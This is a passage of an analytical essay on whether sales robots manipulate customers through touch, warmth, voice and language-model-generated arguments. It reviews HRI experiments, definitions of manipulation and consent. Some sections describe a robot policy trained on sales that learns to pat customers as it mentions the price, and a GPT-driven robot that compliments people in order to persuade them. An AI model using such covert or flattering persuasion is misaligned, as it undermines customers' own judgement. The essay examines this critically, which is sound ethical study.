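| | Teddy-bear robot: 36 people, robot returned half of the hugs | Larger average gifts, no clear difference in how many people gave |
| Trust | Willemse and van Erp; Ren and Belpaeme | No significant difference between people who had contact with the robot and people who did not |
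| Liking | *The persuasive power of robot touch*; Willemse and van Erp; Nandi | More intimacy in one experiment, no clear gain in liking or rapport in the others |
| Purchase | None of these experiments | Not measured |

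## Does touch get round a person's judgement?

A robot's pat could raise sales without manipulating anyone. Clear price tags and good demonstrations also raise sales, and they do so by helping customers decide. Whether a pat gets round customers' judgement depends on how it works. Psychologists have proposed at least five explanations for why people comply more after a touch, mostly to explain touch by humans. Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is, so the same pat can be manipulation under one definition but not another.

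### From the skin to a decision

*Affectionate Touch to Promote Relational, Psychological, and Physical Well-Being in Adulthood* (Jakubiak and Feeney, 2017) describes two ways touch can benefit people. In the relational-cognitive pathway, a person interprets the touch as a sign of love or care and feels more secure. In the neurobiological pathway, touch changes the body directly, without the person needing to interpret it. The model concerns well-being in close relationships, not sales to strangers, but the distinction between the pathways matters in a shop because customers are less likely to notice an effect that needs no interpretation.

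The C-tactile fibre, a slow nerve fibre found mainly in hairy skin, is the best-studied candidate for a direct effect. *Feel-Good Requirements*, which sets out design criteria for robot touch, reports that these fibres respond strongly to forces below 5 millinewtons, about the weight of half a gram. In *Human C-Tactile Afferents Are Tuned to the Temperature of a Skin-Stroking Caress*, Ackerley, Backlund Wasling and colleagues recorded from single fibres while a probe stroked people's forearms at five speeds and three temperatures. The fibres fired most for slow strokes at skin temperature. People usually rate strokes of about 3 cm a second as the most pleasant, though *Pleasantness Only?* (Sailer, Hausmann and Croy, 2020) notes that firing and pleasantness do not always correspond.

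C-tactile fibres could in theory influence people without their noticing much. *C-tactile afferent stimulating touch carries a positive affective value* (Pawling, Cannon and colleagues, 2017) describes patients who have lost their larger touch fibres but still have C-tactile ones. These patients report only a vague sensation when someone strokes them.

A robot can stroke skin in the right way for C-tactile fibres, and *CT-optimized skin stroking delivered by hand or robot is comparable* reports that its strokes are much like those of a human hand. But a pat presses on the arm instead of moving along it, a sleeve covers the skin, and a plastic hand is usually colder than a human one. The fibres also carry signals at only about a metre a second, so a signal from the forearm takes more than half a second to reach the spinal cord. By then, a one-second pat is mostly over. The signal could still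 affect a decision a few seconds later, but the waitresses in the tipping experiment touched some customers on a clothed shoulder, and Koppel and colleagues' slow brushing of bare forearms did not make people more trusting. C-tactile fibres therefore probably explain little of the Midas touch effect, and even less of any effect a plastic hand has through a sleeve.

Touch might instead put people in a better mood, which makes them more agreeable. Hoffmann and Krämer favour this explanation for the students whom their Nao patted, since those students felt better but did not think more highly of the robot. They do not report whether the students who felt better were also the ones who said yes to the course. A good mood should also make people more helpful to everyone, yet the patted students were not clearly more willing to pick up the experimenter's papers. If mood matters, a plastic hand could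 improve it just by being funny. That effect might wear off, as the patted students laughed more than the others during the first three sets of pats but not significantly more during the fourth. But by then the robot had pretended to check its watch, which probably amused both groups.

### What people take a touch to mean

Fisher, Rytting and Heslin, who ran the library experiment, thought that a touch pleases people only if it conveys care and is no more intimate than they want. Other psychologists suggest that when someone touches a person while asking a favour, that person gets the impression that the asker is in real need and trusts them. *Affective touch* combines Jakubiak and Feeney's two pathways in a model of touch as communication, in which the receiver uses the situation to interpret nerve signals. In this model, different touches can carry the same message, such as "things will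 be alright".

Polish research found that men comply less after another man touches them, especially if they are highly homophobic. This supports the idea that the meaning of a touch affects compliance. Two experiments in *Male homophobia, touch, and compliance* found no sign that the homophobia of the man doing the touching also mattered. If a light touch on the arm can raise or lower compliance depending on who receives it, skin contact alone cannot explain the effect.

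It is less clear that people find such a meaning in a robot's touch. Some of Hoffmann and Krämer's students thought the Nao was trying to calm them or form a bond. But the patted students rated its affection at 3.33 out of 5, against 3.13 in the other group, and their closeness to it at 1.92 out of 7, against 2.00. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Perhaps people respond to a friendly gesture without believing that the robot is friendly. *The persuasive power of robot touch* cites research by Clifford Nass and colleagues in which people gave politer answers when a computer asked about its own performance. People who respond to machines this way tend to deny it because they think it inappropriate.

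A touch may also signal status. Major and Heslin found that observers rate the person who touches as more assertive and higher in status than the person touched, so people might comply out of deference. In another experiment, people worked longer on a favour for an experimenter who touched them while asking. Liking did not explain the difference, and the researchers suggested status instead. Deference is an unlikely explanation for the Nao's success, because the students it patted felt slightly more dominant than the others, though this difference could be due to chance. A taller robot that gives expert advice in a shop might have more authority.

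### The discomfort of refusing

A customer who has just accepted a friendly gesture may also feel rude turning down the pan. This would fit the results at the Boston museum, where visitors who came with others gave more after the robot offered its hand. If refusing a robot makes people uncomfortable, they might show physical signs of it.

In *Touching a Mechanical Body*, Li, Ju and Reeves (2016) measured bodily arousal in ten students during an anatomy lesson from a Nao robot. The robot asked them to touch or point to 13 parts of its body, while a sensor on the fingers of their other hand recorded skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Touching parts that people rarely touch on each other, such as the buttocks, caused more arousal than touching the hands or feet. Nine of the ten students showed this pattern. Arousal did not differ in this way when the students only pointed, which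 suggests that they applied human rules about touching to the robot.

The experiment differed from a robot touching a customer in a shop, because the students touched the robot. They also all followed the same sequence of requests, which may have affected the results because skin conductance responses tend to weaken with repetition. Arms are among the parts that people touch most freely on each other, so a pat on the forearm may cause little arousal. However, Chen and colleagues found that skin conductance rose whenever their nursing robot touched people. Their participants' expressions ranged from amused to fearful. Arousal alone does not show whether someone is more likely to buy something.

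If a pat on the sleeve from a robot's plastic hand persuades a customer, the most likely reasons are that the customer finds it amusing, takes it as vaguely friendly or feels awkward about refusing. All three normally require the customer to feel the pat. None of the experiments shows which of them, if any, would affect a purchase.

### Four definitions of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) compares many proposed definitions of manipulation, four of which are especially useful for judging whether a robot's pat is manipulative.

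Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally influencing someone's decision in a hidden way, by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. An influence is hidden if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it if they tried. For example, diners in a cafeteria can see that the healthy food is at eye level, but may not realise that its position affects what they choose. Susser and colleagues think this is plausibly manipulation, though its benefits might justify it.

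The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative even though everyone can see them. Susser and colleagues reply that these are probably failed attempts at hidden influence. That is hard to believe of a teenager who nags for a new phone and hides nothing.

Cass Sunstein, who helped to popularise nudges, calls an influence manipulative in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) when it does too little to engage people's capacity to think a choice over. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) changes the test to whether the influence respects that capacity. The change helps with harmless cases such as dressing smartly for an interview, which does not appeal to the interviewer's reflection but which few people would call disrespectful. Both versions still leave a lot to judgement, because people who disagree about whether the robot's pat is manipulative will probably also disagree about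 whether it respects the customer.

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when people focus on something that matters little to their choice. On this view, a robot's pat could manipulate customers by making them feel grateful to a machine that has done them no favour, or by distracting them from the price. Philosophers disagree about whether the belief or feeling must actually be faulty, or the manipulator need only think it is.

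Under the fourth definition, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. Most philosophers who write about pressure regard it as one kind of manipulation among several. In his more recent theory (2025), Noggle tries to unite pressure and trickery by arguing that both work through mistakes. A person who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against their own better judgement.

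### Three versions of the pat

How these definitions apply to the pan-shop case depends on its details. In all three versions below, the robot recommends the 400-yuan pan and tells the truth about it.

- **The explained pat.** The robot says that it pats customers because this makes some of them more likely to buy, and then pats the customer's forearm.
- **The timed pat.** The company has trained the robot's policy on sales, and the policy has learned to pat customers just as it mentions the price. The customer feels the pat but gets no explanation.
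- **The unnoticed pat.** The robot's hand touches the customer's sleeve so lightly that the customer does not notice.

The table shows whether each version would be manipulation, assuming that the pat makes customers more likely to buy.

| Definition | Explained pat | Timed pat | Unnoticed pat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if the company intends it | Yes |
| Too little appeal to reflection | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
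| Faulty belief, desire or emotion | Only if it still creates a misplaced feeling | Yes, if it distracts from the price or creates undeserved goodwill | Only if it makes the pan seem better than it is |
| Pressure | Yes, if it makes refusing awkward | Yes, if it makes refusing awkward | No |

The first and last definitions give opposite verdicts on the explained and unnoticed pats. Hidden influence depends on what the customer knows, so a company can remove it by explaining the pat. Pressure depends on how hard it is for the customer to refuse, and an explanation may not make refusing any easier. A customer who knows exactly why the robot is holding their arm can still feel rude walking away, whereas nobody feels awkward about a touch they never noticed.

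The timed pat could be manipulation under all four definitions, but perhaps nobody at the company chose to have the robots pat customers when they heard the price, or even knew it was happening. Susser and colleagues' definition requires intention, so the company might argue that it only rewarded sales. That argument weakens once managers have seen the pattern in the robots' records and let it continue. The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids the problem by describing manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator does not care whether the method reveals any reason to do what the manipulator wants. This description fits a company that trains a robot purely on sales, because the training rewards any pat that leads to a sale, whether or not it helps the customer choose.

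A policy could also learn to pat only certain customers, such as those who hesitate. Susser and colleagues worry about this kind of targeting, in which a company uses data to find out when a particular person is easy to influence. Their examples come mainly from websites and apps, but they use "online" broadly enough to include physical places with connected sensors.

A company might reply that robots in narrow aisles will touch some customers anyway, so it may as well choose when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man on a crowded underground train. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but that does not entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

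The customer may also be better off with the 400-yuan pan. Under Noggle's definition, the pat is still manipulation if it worked through a misplaced feeling. Massimo Renzo, another philosopher, holds that manipulation can lead people to do what they have good reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Most philosophers would add that some manipulation is justified, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Selling someone a better pan is a much weaker justification, particularly when the robot could explain what makes it better.

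### Unnoticed touch and unnoticed effects

A customer can feel a pat without knowing that it changed their decision, just as a diner can see where the food is in the cafeteria without knowing that its position affected their choice. Critics who call a robot's touch covert may mean either that customers don't notice the touch or that they don't notice its effect, and the evidence for these two claims is different.

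Humanoid robots would struggle to touch people unnoticed. Every student patted by Hoffmann and Krämer's robot reported the touch afterwards, and 22 of the 24 looked at their hand during the first set of pats. Students whom it didn't pat also tended to watch the robot's arm as it moved above theirs, so the movement alone draws attention. A robot might be more likely to escape notice if it brushed a customer's fingers while handing over a pan.

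People sometimes fail to notice being touched. The British Psychological Society's *Living with touch* gives the example of a passenger who realises only several stops later that a pickpocket has taken their wallet. But this does not show that an unnoticed touch can change what someone decides. In a review of research on touch, Gallace and Spence claim that it can increase compliance whether or not people remember it, but people may forget a touch they noticed at the time. Two Guéguen papers tested whether people had to notice the touch, but they cannot settle the question because a journal has retracted both, as Retraction Watch reported. There is therefore little reason to believe that an unnoticed pat would persuade someone to buy something, though nobody has shown that it would not.

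It is more plausible that touch influences people without their noticing. The Nao's pats seem to have changed some students' answers while barely changing their opinion of the robot or the conversation. Hoffmann and Krämer suggest that the pats worked on a "subconscious, emotional level", but their evidence does not establish this. They do not report asking students why they had said yes, and some may have known that the robot had charmed them.

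Even a thoughtful customer might be unable to tell whether a pat had influenced them. In the earlier illustration, a pat raised the share of customers who bought an extra from 10% to 12%, or from 100 to 120 in every 1,000. If the pat put nobody off, only 20 of those 120 buyers, or one in six, bought because of it. Yet all 120 could give a sensible reason for the purchase. The company would know the size of the effect but not which customers the pat had influenced.

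### An experiment to tell them apart

To find out whether customers respond to the contact itself or to what they take it to mean, researchers could keep the contact the same and change the explanation. Before the customers met the robot, staff would tell half of them that a fault sometimes makes its arm drop, and tell the other half nothing. Within each half, the robot would touch some customers on the forearm, chosen at random, and stop its hand just above the forearm of the rest. The robot would recommend the same pan to everyone, and the till would record what they bought.

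If the pat increased sales only among customers who had not heard about a fault, its effect would depend on people seeing it as a deliberate gesture. If it increased sales equally in both groups, the contact, or perhaps the surprise, would be enough. Customers might trust a faulty robot less, but this would apply whether or not it touched them, so it should not distort the comparison much.

Another group would be told, as in the first version of the pan-shop case, that the robot pats people to make them more likely to buy. The philosopher Alan Strudler describes manipulation as influence that works only because the person is unaware of how it works. If the explanation made the effect disappear, the unexplained pat would fit that description. If the effect survived, customers would be unable or unwilling to resist it even after a warning, so disclosure would not be enough. Researchers could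 also ask customers after they had paid whether the pat had influenced them. If patted customers bought more but denied any influence as often as the others, they probably would not have noticed the effect.

Testing an unnoticed touch would require a separate check that people can't detect it. Researchers could mix very light touches with near misses and ask volunteers to guess which was which. If the volunteers were right only about half the time, the touch would be light enough for the shop to compare with a near miss. It would be a mistake to pat everyone in the same way and sort them afterwards by whether they had noticed, as *Touch, compliance, and awareness of tactile contact* reportedly did with smokers. People who notice a light touch may be more alert or wary than those who don't, and so might respond differently to any request.

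The main obstacle is again the number of customers required. An experimenter would need about 31,000 to detect that the story about a fault had eliminated a rise in sales from 10% to 12%, roughly four times as many as to detect the rise itself. ASD's hundred robots received about 31,000 customers on each day of their trial.

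## Do warmth and voice persuade in the same way?

A company that stopped its robot from patting customers could still heat the robot's hands, give it a livelier voice or have it nod and gesture. Warmth seems to make a robot more pleasant to hold, but there is little reason to think it makes people more generous or more likely to buy. A lively voice makes a robot seem more charming, but it has not reliably changed what people do. The robot's words probably matter more than its temperature or tone.

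### Warm hands and hot coffee

In *Can you hold my hand?* (2012), Nie and colleagues showed 39 people a clip from a horror film. Some held a robot's warm hand, some held a cold one and the rest held nothing. Warmth and hand-holding seemed to make people trust the robot more and feel friendlier towards it. But with about 13 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences. Nie and colleagues also warn that people may react badly if they expect a human touch from something that looks like a machine.

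According to *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, Block and Kuchenbecker found that people who tried several kinds of robot hug felt safer and more comfortable when the robot was soft and warm. Because they could compare the hugs, some may have guessed which one the researchers hoped they would prefer. In later tests, 48 people tried a heated, inflatable hugging robot. They liked gentle squeezes and quick responses, and disliked slow arms and badly placed hands, which suggests that temperature is only part of what makes a hug pleasant.

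Researchers sometimes blame cold hands when a robot's touch has no effect. Willemse, Toet and van Erp suggested this after their Nao touched people's shoulders during a frightening film without calming them. Its plastic hand was at room temperature, about 20°C, and they proposed heating it to 32°C, roughly the temperature of skin. But people's heart rates did fall in a later experiment, although Willemse and van Erp did not describe that robot's hand as any warmer. They suspected that letting people get used to the robot before the film had helped.

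The idea that physical warmth changes how people treat each other comes largely from two experiments that Williams and Bargh published in 2008. People who held a hot cup of coffee judged someone else's personality to be warmer, and people who held a heat pad more often chose a reward for another person instead of for themselves. If these effects were real, a heated robot hand might make customers kinder to the company using the robot. But Chabris and colleagues repeated both experiments with over three times as many people and found no evidence of either effect (*No Evidence That Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth*).

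| Experiment | Williams and Bargh | Chabris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hot coffee and judgements of personality | r = .28, 41 people | r = −.03, 128 people |
| Heat pad and choosing a reward for someone else | r = .31, 53 people | r = .02, 177 people |

Unlike the restaurant and shop experiments on touch, the repeats were also double-blind, which protects against bias. Their average correlation is almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about .11 either way. That rules out effects as large as the original ones. A correlation of .03, which was enough to raise sales of an extra from 10% to 12% in the earlier illustration, remains possible, but the repeats give no reason to expect it.

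The failed replications do not contradict the research on hugs, because a cup of coffee is unrelated to the person being judged, whereas a robot's temperature is a feature of the robot itself. People may prefer a heated robot because it is more comfortable, as a heated car seat is, without becoming any kinder. This preference would hardly matter for the pat in the pan shop, because very little heat passes through a sleeve in a second. A company would gain more from warm hands if its robots shook hands with customers or hugged them.

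Holding a robot can also make people more tense. The University of Amsterdam's *Breathing robots reveal how fear spreads through touch* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 100 students hugged a plush robot during a scary film. A motor moved the robot's ribcage calmly, fast or not at all. Heart rates rose most among students whose robot breathed fast, which the researchers interpret as fear passing from the robot to the person. A seller might use this effect to make an offer feel urgent, but the students were already watching something frightening and weren't being sold anything.

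### Changing the tone

Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu (2012), in *Designing persuasive robots*, compared a robot's vocal cues with its bodily ones. The robot spoke the same words with either a flat or a lively intonation, with and without body language. The livelier voice did not make people more likely to say that they would follow the robot's advice. In a related paper, Mutlu reported that all the other cues he examined, verbal and non-verbal, did affect how persuasive a robot was. This suggests that gestures and gaze may work better than intonation. But listeners had hardly noticed the difference between the two voices, so the comparison was not an entirely fair test of intonation.

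In *Speech Melody Matters*, Fischer, Niebuhr and colleagues made bigger changes to computer speech. One version resembled the delivery of Steve Jobs, the late head of Apple, whom many people considered a gifted speaker. It was higher, louder and faster, with a wider pitch range, more emphasis and fewer hesitations. The other resembled the flatter delivery of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. Neither sounded like the man himself, because the researchers changed the melody and rhythm but not the underlying voice.

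Three studies tested the two versions. In the first, a small robot in an online video asked 209 people to fill in the longer of two questionnaires. In the second, two small robots recommended competing sights for an imaginary trip to Paris, and 15 people each chose between their suggestions seven times. In the third, a large service robot lectured 31 students about healthy living, and the researchers later offered them fruit or sweets.

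| What people did | Jobs-like speech | Zuckerberg-like speech |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the longer questionnaire | 79% | 72% |
| Chose the sight the robot recommended | 59% | 41% |
| Took fruit instead of sweets | 44% | 33% |

All three differences favour the livelier speech, but none is well established. The gap in the first study could easily be due to chance, and detecting a real gap of seven points would take almost 600 people per group. In the third study, seven students took fruit in one group and five in the other. All the students let the robot measure their blood pressure and took the stairs, whichever voice they had heard.

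Fischer and colleagues report the second result as significant, with p = .043, but their test statistic (t = 2.11 with 14 degrees of freedom) corresponds to p = .053 on an ordinary two-sided test. They also combined the first and third studies and found a significant difference on a one-sided test, with p = .03. However, the counts in their paper add up to 87 of 117 people who did as the Jobs-like robot wanted and 83 of 123 for the other robot, which gives a one-sided p of about .12.

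The ratings were more consistent. In all three studies, people rated the robot with the Jobs-like speech as more enthusiastic, charming and passionate, but not as significantly more persuasive or convincing. As with robot touch, a company could expect a livelier voice to make its robot more appealing, but could not count on it to increase sales.

Changing what the robot says may work better. Fischer and colleagues describe experiments by Andrist and colleagues, who also had two robots recommend sights to visit. People more often followed the robot that sounded like an expert, for instance because it spoke fluently, ordered its points logically and mentioned its experience of helping others. Unlike a pat, though, what a robot says can be a lie, as when a shop robot claims experience it doesn't have.

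### Gestures, mistakes and resistance

Social cues can also provoke reactance, the urge to push back against someone who seems to be limiting one's freedom to choose. Ghazali and colleagues had people decide which of three charities should receive a euro, then had a robot argue for a different one. They repeated this over five decisions and recorded how often people switched. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which spoke from a script. According to Vonschallen and colleagues, the model Ghazali and colleagues developed uses trust and liking to predict both compliance and reactance. This implies that a gesture could help a seller if it makes the robot more likeable, but backfire if customers find it pushy.

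A robot's mistakes may cancel out any persuasive benefit of its gestures. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied 50 men who talked to a Pepper robot controlled by a hidden person. With half of the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. With the others, it used the same script but stayed still. The men chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island and ranked five paintings. Pepper then disagreed with them, and the researchers recorded whether the men changed their minds.

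Pepper behaved sensibly in the first two rounds. In the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad logic. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, these errors cut its influence on the men's decisions by more than half, and trust fell sharply whether or not Pepper was expressive.

When the expressive Pepper made mistakes, the men showed more activity in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. Men with higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. The researchers interpreted this as suspicion, as though the robot had broken a social rule rather than malfunctioned. They did not find these reactions linked in the same way in the group with the motionless robot.

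In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report that errors reduced trust and influence with both kinds of robot, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded to the errors. Headlines about mistakes being more damaging for expressive robots go a little further than these findings. The analysis linking brain activity, oxytocin, trust and decisions was exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for patterns instead of testing one they had fixed in advance. Further checks, including some that varied the order of the rounds, gave it only limited support. All the participants were men, and Pepper did not touch them.

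For a shop, the more reliable finding is that a robot loses much of its influence when it gives bad advice, however friendly its manner. This fits the experiment in which a robot's touch increased older adults' trust only if the robot made no mistakes. However, Pepper's mistakes were obvious at once, whereas customers may never suspect a robot that smoothly recommends an unnecessarily expensive pan.

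### A robot that writes its own arguments

The robots in most of these experiments followed scripts. Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, instead connected a Pepper robot to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote its arguments and chose its gestures. Twelve people each divided 100 Swiss francs among fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects and 400 grams of food among five types of ingredient. After each decision, Pepper argued for giving more to the option that had received the least, and the person could question it before deciding again.

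People followed Pepper's suggestions in 22 of 36 attempts (61%), including 9 of 12 for the meal, 7 of 12 for the lessons and 6 of 12 for the charities. The suggestions were modest, such as moving 10 francs or about 34 grams, and Pepper kept complimenting people whether or not they agreed with it. One participant followed all three suggestions and then said the robot was not persuasive at all.

Nobody in the pilot made the same decisions without a robot arguing, so the 61% figure may include people who would have changed their minds anyway, and it doesn't show how often a talking robot persuades people. This is a serious problem because Pepper recommended giving more to the option that had least, and people who reconsider an uneven split will often do that without being told to. A fair comparison would ask another group to think again in silence, or to read the same arguments on a card.

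The percentage is also very uncertain because the 36 attempts came from only 12 people, and someone who gives in once may be more likely to give in again. If each person always reacted the same way, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths. The money was imaginary, and people's broader attitudes to the topics did not noticeably change. The pilot shows that a robot can hold such a conversation and that people will sometimes adopt its suggestions.

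Pepper did this even though it misheard at least part of 39% of what people told it, paused for about three seconds before answering and could not be interrupted. Since those sessions in 2024, the team has built a version that replies in under a second and lets people interrupt. All 12 participants thought the robot would be more persuasive if it knew more about them, and a shop robot that asks about household size and budget already collects some of that information.

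### Adding touch to speech

Testing whether touch adds anything to a persuasive voice requires comparing a robot that speaks with one that speaks and touches. The scoping review *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* found 11 robots that combined speech and touch, and five studies that made this comparison. Touch improved the results in four of the five, but this is less encouraging for a seller than it sounds because of what the researchers measured.

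One of the four is Arnold and Scheutz's video study, in which participants only watched a robot touch someone else. Another is Willemse and van Erp's, in which touch increased intimacy but not donations. In the third, 26 young adults wore a small plush lion on the upper arm, attached to a cuff that could squeeze, vibrate and warm up. These sensations made the lion's messages easier to understand and increased people's affection for it. The fourth is the counselling experiment in which Pepper held students' hands. None of the four studies found that touch made people more willing to spend money.

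The counselling experiment varied both touch and voice, though it involved only 30 students. The voice affected both how readily they confided in Pepper and how attached they felt to it. Holding hands increased their attachment more when the voice was mechanical, but attachment was highest when Pepper held their hands and sounded human. The value of a touch may therefore depend on the voice that goes with it, so a company cannot simply add the effect of a pat to the effect of a pleasant voice.

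Speech can also encourage people to touch a robot. In a Dutch experiment, Pepper offered 50 students a handshake, a hug and other friendly contact. Students seldom responded when it only held out a hand or opened its arms. They touched it far more often when it also said something like "Let me shake your hand", although they did not like the robot any better. A robot can pat someone's arm without waiting for a response, but it needs words, or at least a very clear gesture, to get a handshake.

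A robot's voice may determine whether people come close enough for it to touch them. Fischer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people stood furthest from a robot with a synthetic voice. When the robot had a recorded human voice, they came closer to it than they would to a person. Speech can also make touch more comforting. In one Japanese experiment, 37 students withstood stronger electrical pain when a robot arm stroked them and spoke like a carer than when it stroked them silently.

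### What a rule on touch would miss

A rule that only banned robots from patting customers would probably not restrict their most effective means of persuasion. The robots in ASD's shops already sell by talking. In their work on generative agents, Vonschallen and colleagues distinguish what an agent says from how it says it, and note that such agents have sometimes persuaded people better than humans did. A robot can adapt its arguments to each customer and answer objections when it talks, but not when it pats someone.

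The theories of persuasion they review also give touch a smaller role. One influential theory holds that people who are willing and able to think about a message respond mainly to its arguments, while others rely more on superficial cues, such as the speaker's attractiveness. If a pat is such a cue, it should work best on customers who are tired, hurried or indifferent. Opinions formed this way also tend to fade, but in a shop the effect only has to last until the customer has paid.

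A rule on touch would still be useful even though speech is more powerful. Unlike an argument about a pan, a pat gives customers no claim to question. Some people also object to being touched by a machine, and a ban would prevent that even if sales stayed the same.

Tone of voice is harder to regulate than words or touch. Clifford Nass and Scott Brave, who studied how people respond to talking machines, argued that no voice is emotionally neutral. A company can build a robot that never touches people, but if the robot speaks, someone has to choose how it sounds.

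## Can a customer consent to a persuasive touch?

A customer can agree to let a sales robot pat their arm, but in the pan-shop case nobody asks. Asking would be a smaller improvement than it seems, because a customer who says yes may have agreed to much less than the shop assumes, and the pat may influence them even if they know its purpose.

### Three permissions

A shop may treat a customer's yes to a robot as permission for three different things: touching them at all, touching them as a seller while they decide what to buy, and recording their reactions to improve future selling. People can accept one without the others. A man who shakes the robot's hand for a photograph has not agreed to a pat on the arm while he compares prices. Someone who enjoys hugging a companion robot may not want its maker to find out that they spend more after a hug.

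People seem to care about the purpose of a touch, even when the touch is the same. In *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013), a robot rubbed the forearms of 56 students with a towel-covered hand as they lay on a hospital bed. It told half of them that it was cleaning their arm and spoke reassuringly to the others. Of the 28 students it tried to reassure, 10 said they would have preferred it not to touch them, compared with 1 of the 28 who were told it was cleaning. With so few students, the true share who would object to a comforting touch could be anywhere from about 20% to 55%. Nobody has run the same experiment with a touch meant to sell something, but a shop cannot assume that a customer who accepts help with a heavy pan would also accept a pat meant to persuade them to buy.

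Agreeing to be recorded is also separate from agreeing to be touched. The students in *The persuasive power of robot touch* knew that the researchers would film them talking to a robot, but the researchers deliberately did not mention that it might touch them. The researchers had approval from an ethics committee and explained everything afterwards. A company that tested different pats on thousands of customers would be running a much larger experiment, perhaps with neither safeguard.

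If a company trains its robots on the recorded reactions of customers who agreed, the robots will also use that training on people who did not. Deleting a customer's video later does not undo the training.

### What makes a yes valid

Doctors and researchers generally consider consent valid if people know what they are agreeing to, are free to refuse, agree to the specific act, and can change their minds. The robot's pat in the pan shop meets none of these conditions.

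To be informed enough to consent, the customer would have to know that the robot is about to touch them and that the touch is meant to sell pans. A sign at the door about "friendly gestures" might disclose the touch, but it would hide the purpose. If the company has measured how much the pat raises sales, it should arguably tell customers that too. Some customers will misunderstand even a simple explanation. Chen and colleagues excluded 6 of their 63 recruits for misunderstanding what the robot was doing, and those recruits were students in a quiet room, without the distractions of a shop.

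Freedom to refuse is harder to judge, because people often put up with things they dislike. Eleven of the 56 students in the nursing experiment said they would rather the robot had not touched them, but a few minutes later all 56 let it rub their arm again. Some may have minded only slightly, and others may have felt they owed it to the researchers to continue. Either way, a shop cannot assume that a customer who stands still has agreed. A shop can also pressure customers to accept touch, for example by giving a coupon only to people who shake the robot's hand.

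Consent to a robot's touch may not carry over when circumstances change. A customer who shakes the robot's hand at the entrance has not agreed to be patted at the shelf. Similarly, consent given in March does not cover a visit in June if a software update has since made the robot pat people who hesitate over a price.

A one-second pat is over before most people can object or change their minds, so the customer can only prevent the next one. This is a good reason to ask first. A longer touch, such as a handshake or a hug, gives people time to pull away if the robot lets them.

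A passer-by on the way to another shop has agreed to even less than the customer, who started a conversation. People in busy places accept accidental bumps, and the tort of battery makes some allowance for everyday contact, but a pat meant to draw someone into a shop is deliberate. Consent to filming is more difficult, because a robot has to see people before it can ask them anything. The company could use those images to avoid collisions and then discard them, without using them for training.

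All of this assumes that the customer is an adult who can understand the question, but a young child or a person with advanced dementia may not be able to.

### Experiments on warning people

Chen and colleagues expected people to prefer a warning before being touched. Their robot spoke to half of the students before touching them and to the other half only afterwards. The students it spoke to beforehand were more aroused, reported fewer positive feelings and wished more strongly that it had not touched them. After the researchers corrected for comparing 11 measures, only the difference in arousal remained significant.

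A later experiment with Pepper had the opposite result. In *Gaze and Height Design for Acceptable Touch Behaviors*, Shiomi, Hirano and colleagues had 32 people lie on a bed while Pepper touched their left shoulder and explained why, either beforehand or afterward. People rated the touch as safer and more comfortable, and liked the robot more, when the explanation came first. Pepper also crouched to the person's eye level in some sessions, which made no detectable difference.

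| | Chen and colleagues | Shiomi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Human-sized, with no face | Pepper, which made eye contact |
| Participants | 56 students in Atlanta, each of whom heard one version | 32 young adults in Japan, each of whom tried every version |
| Words before the touch | "I am going to rub your arm", or general reassurance | The reason for the touch |
| Effect of speaking first | More arousal and a stronger wish for no touch | Higher ratings for safety, comfort and liking |

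The wording of the warning may explain part of the conflict. In the nursing experiment, the warning before a comforting touch was "Everything will be all right, you are doing well", which did not mention touch. Only 14 of the 56 students heard the robot announce that it would rub their arm. But wording is probably not the whole explanation, because the researchers found no sign that the warning worked better before cleaning, when it did mention touch, than before comforting.

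The robot's voice may also have startled people. The robot had stood silent for two minutes before speaking, and three of the students it warned complained that its voice made them jump. The students it did not warn still saw its arm coming, since the hand took about seven seconds to reach them. Skin conductance rose in response to whatever the robot did first, whether it spoke or moved. The slow reach may therefore have been a gentler warning than the voice.

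In the Pepper experiment, by contrast, each person went through four sessions, so after the first they knew Pepper would touch them. They could also compare the versions, and some may have guessed which one the researchers expected them to prefer. Shiomi and colleagues suggest that Pepper's appearance, its eye contact and cultural differences may have mattered too.

Most plausibly, people welcome a clear explanation from a robot that already has their attention, and dislike a sudden announcement from one that has been silent. The robot in the pan shop is already talking to the customer, so its voice would be less likely to startle them. However, it would have to explain that the touch was meant to sell something, and neither experiment tested that kind of explanation. Earlier video research by Law and Scheutz suggests that learning a robot's purpose can make its touch seem less appropriate.

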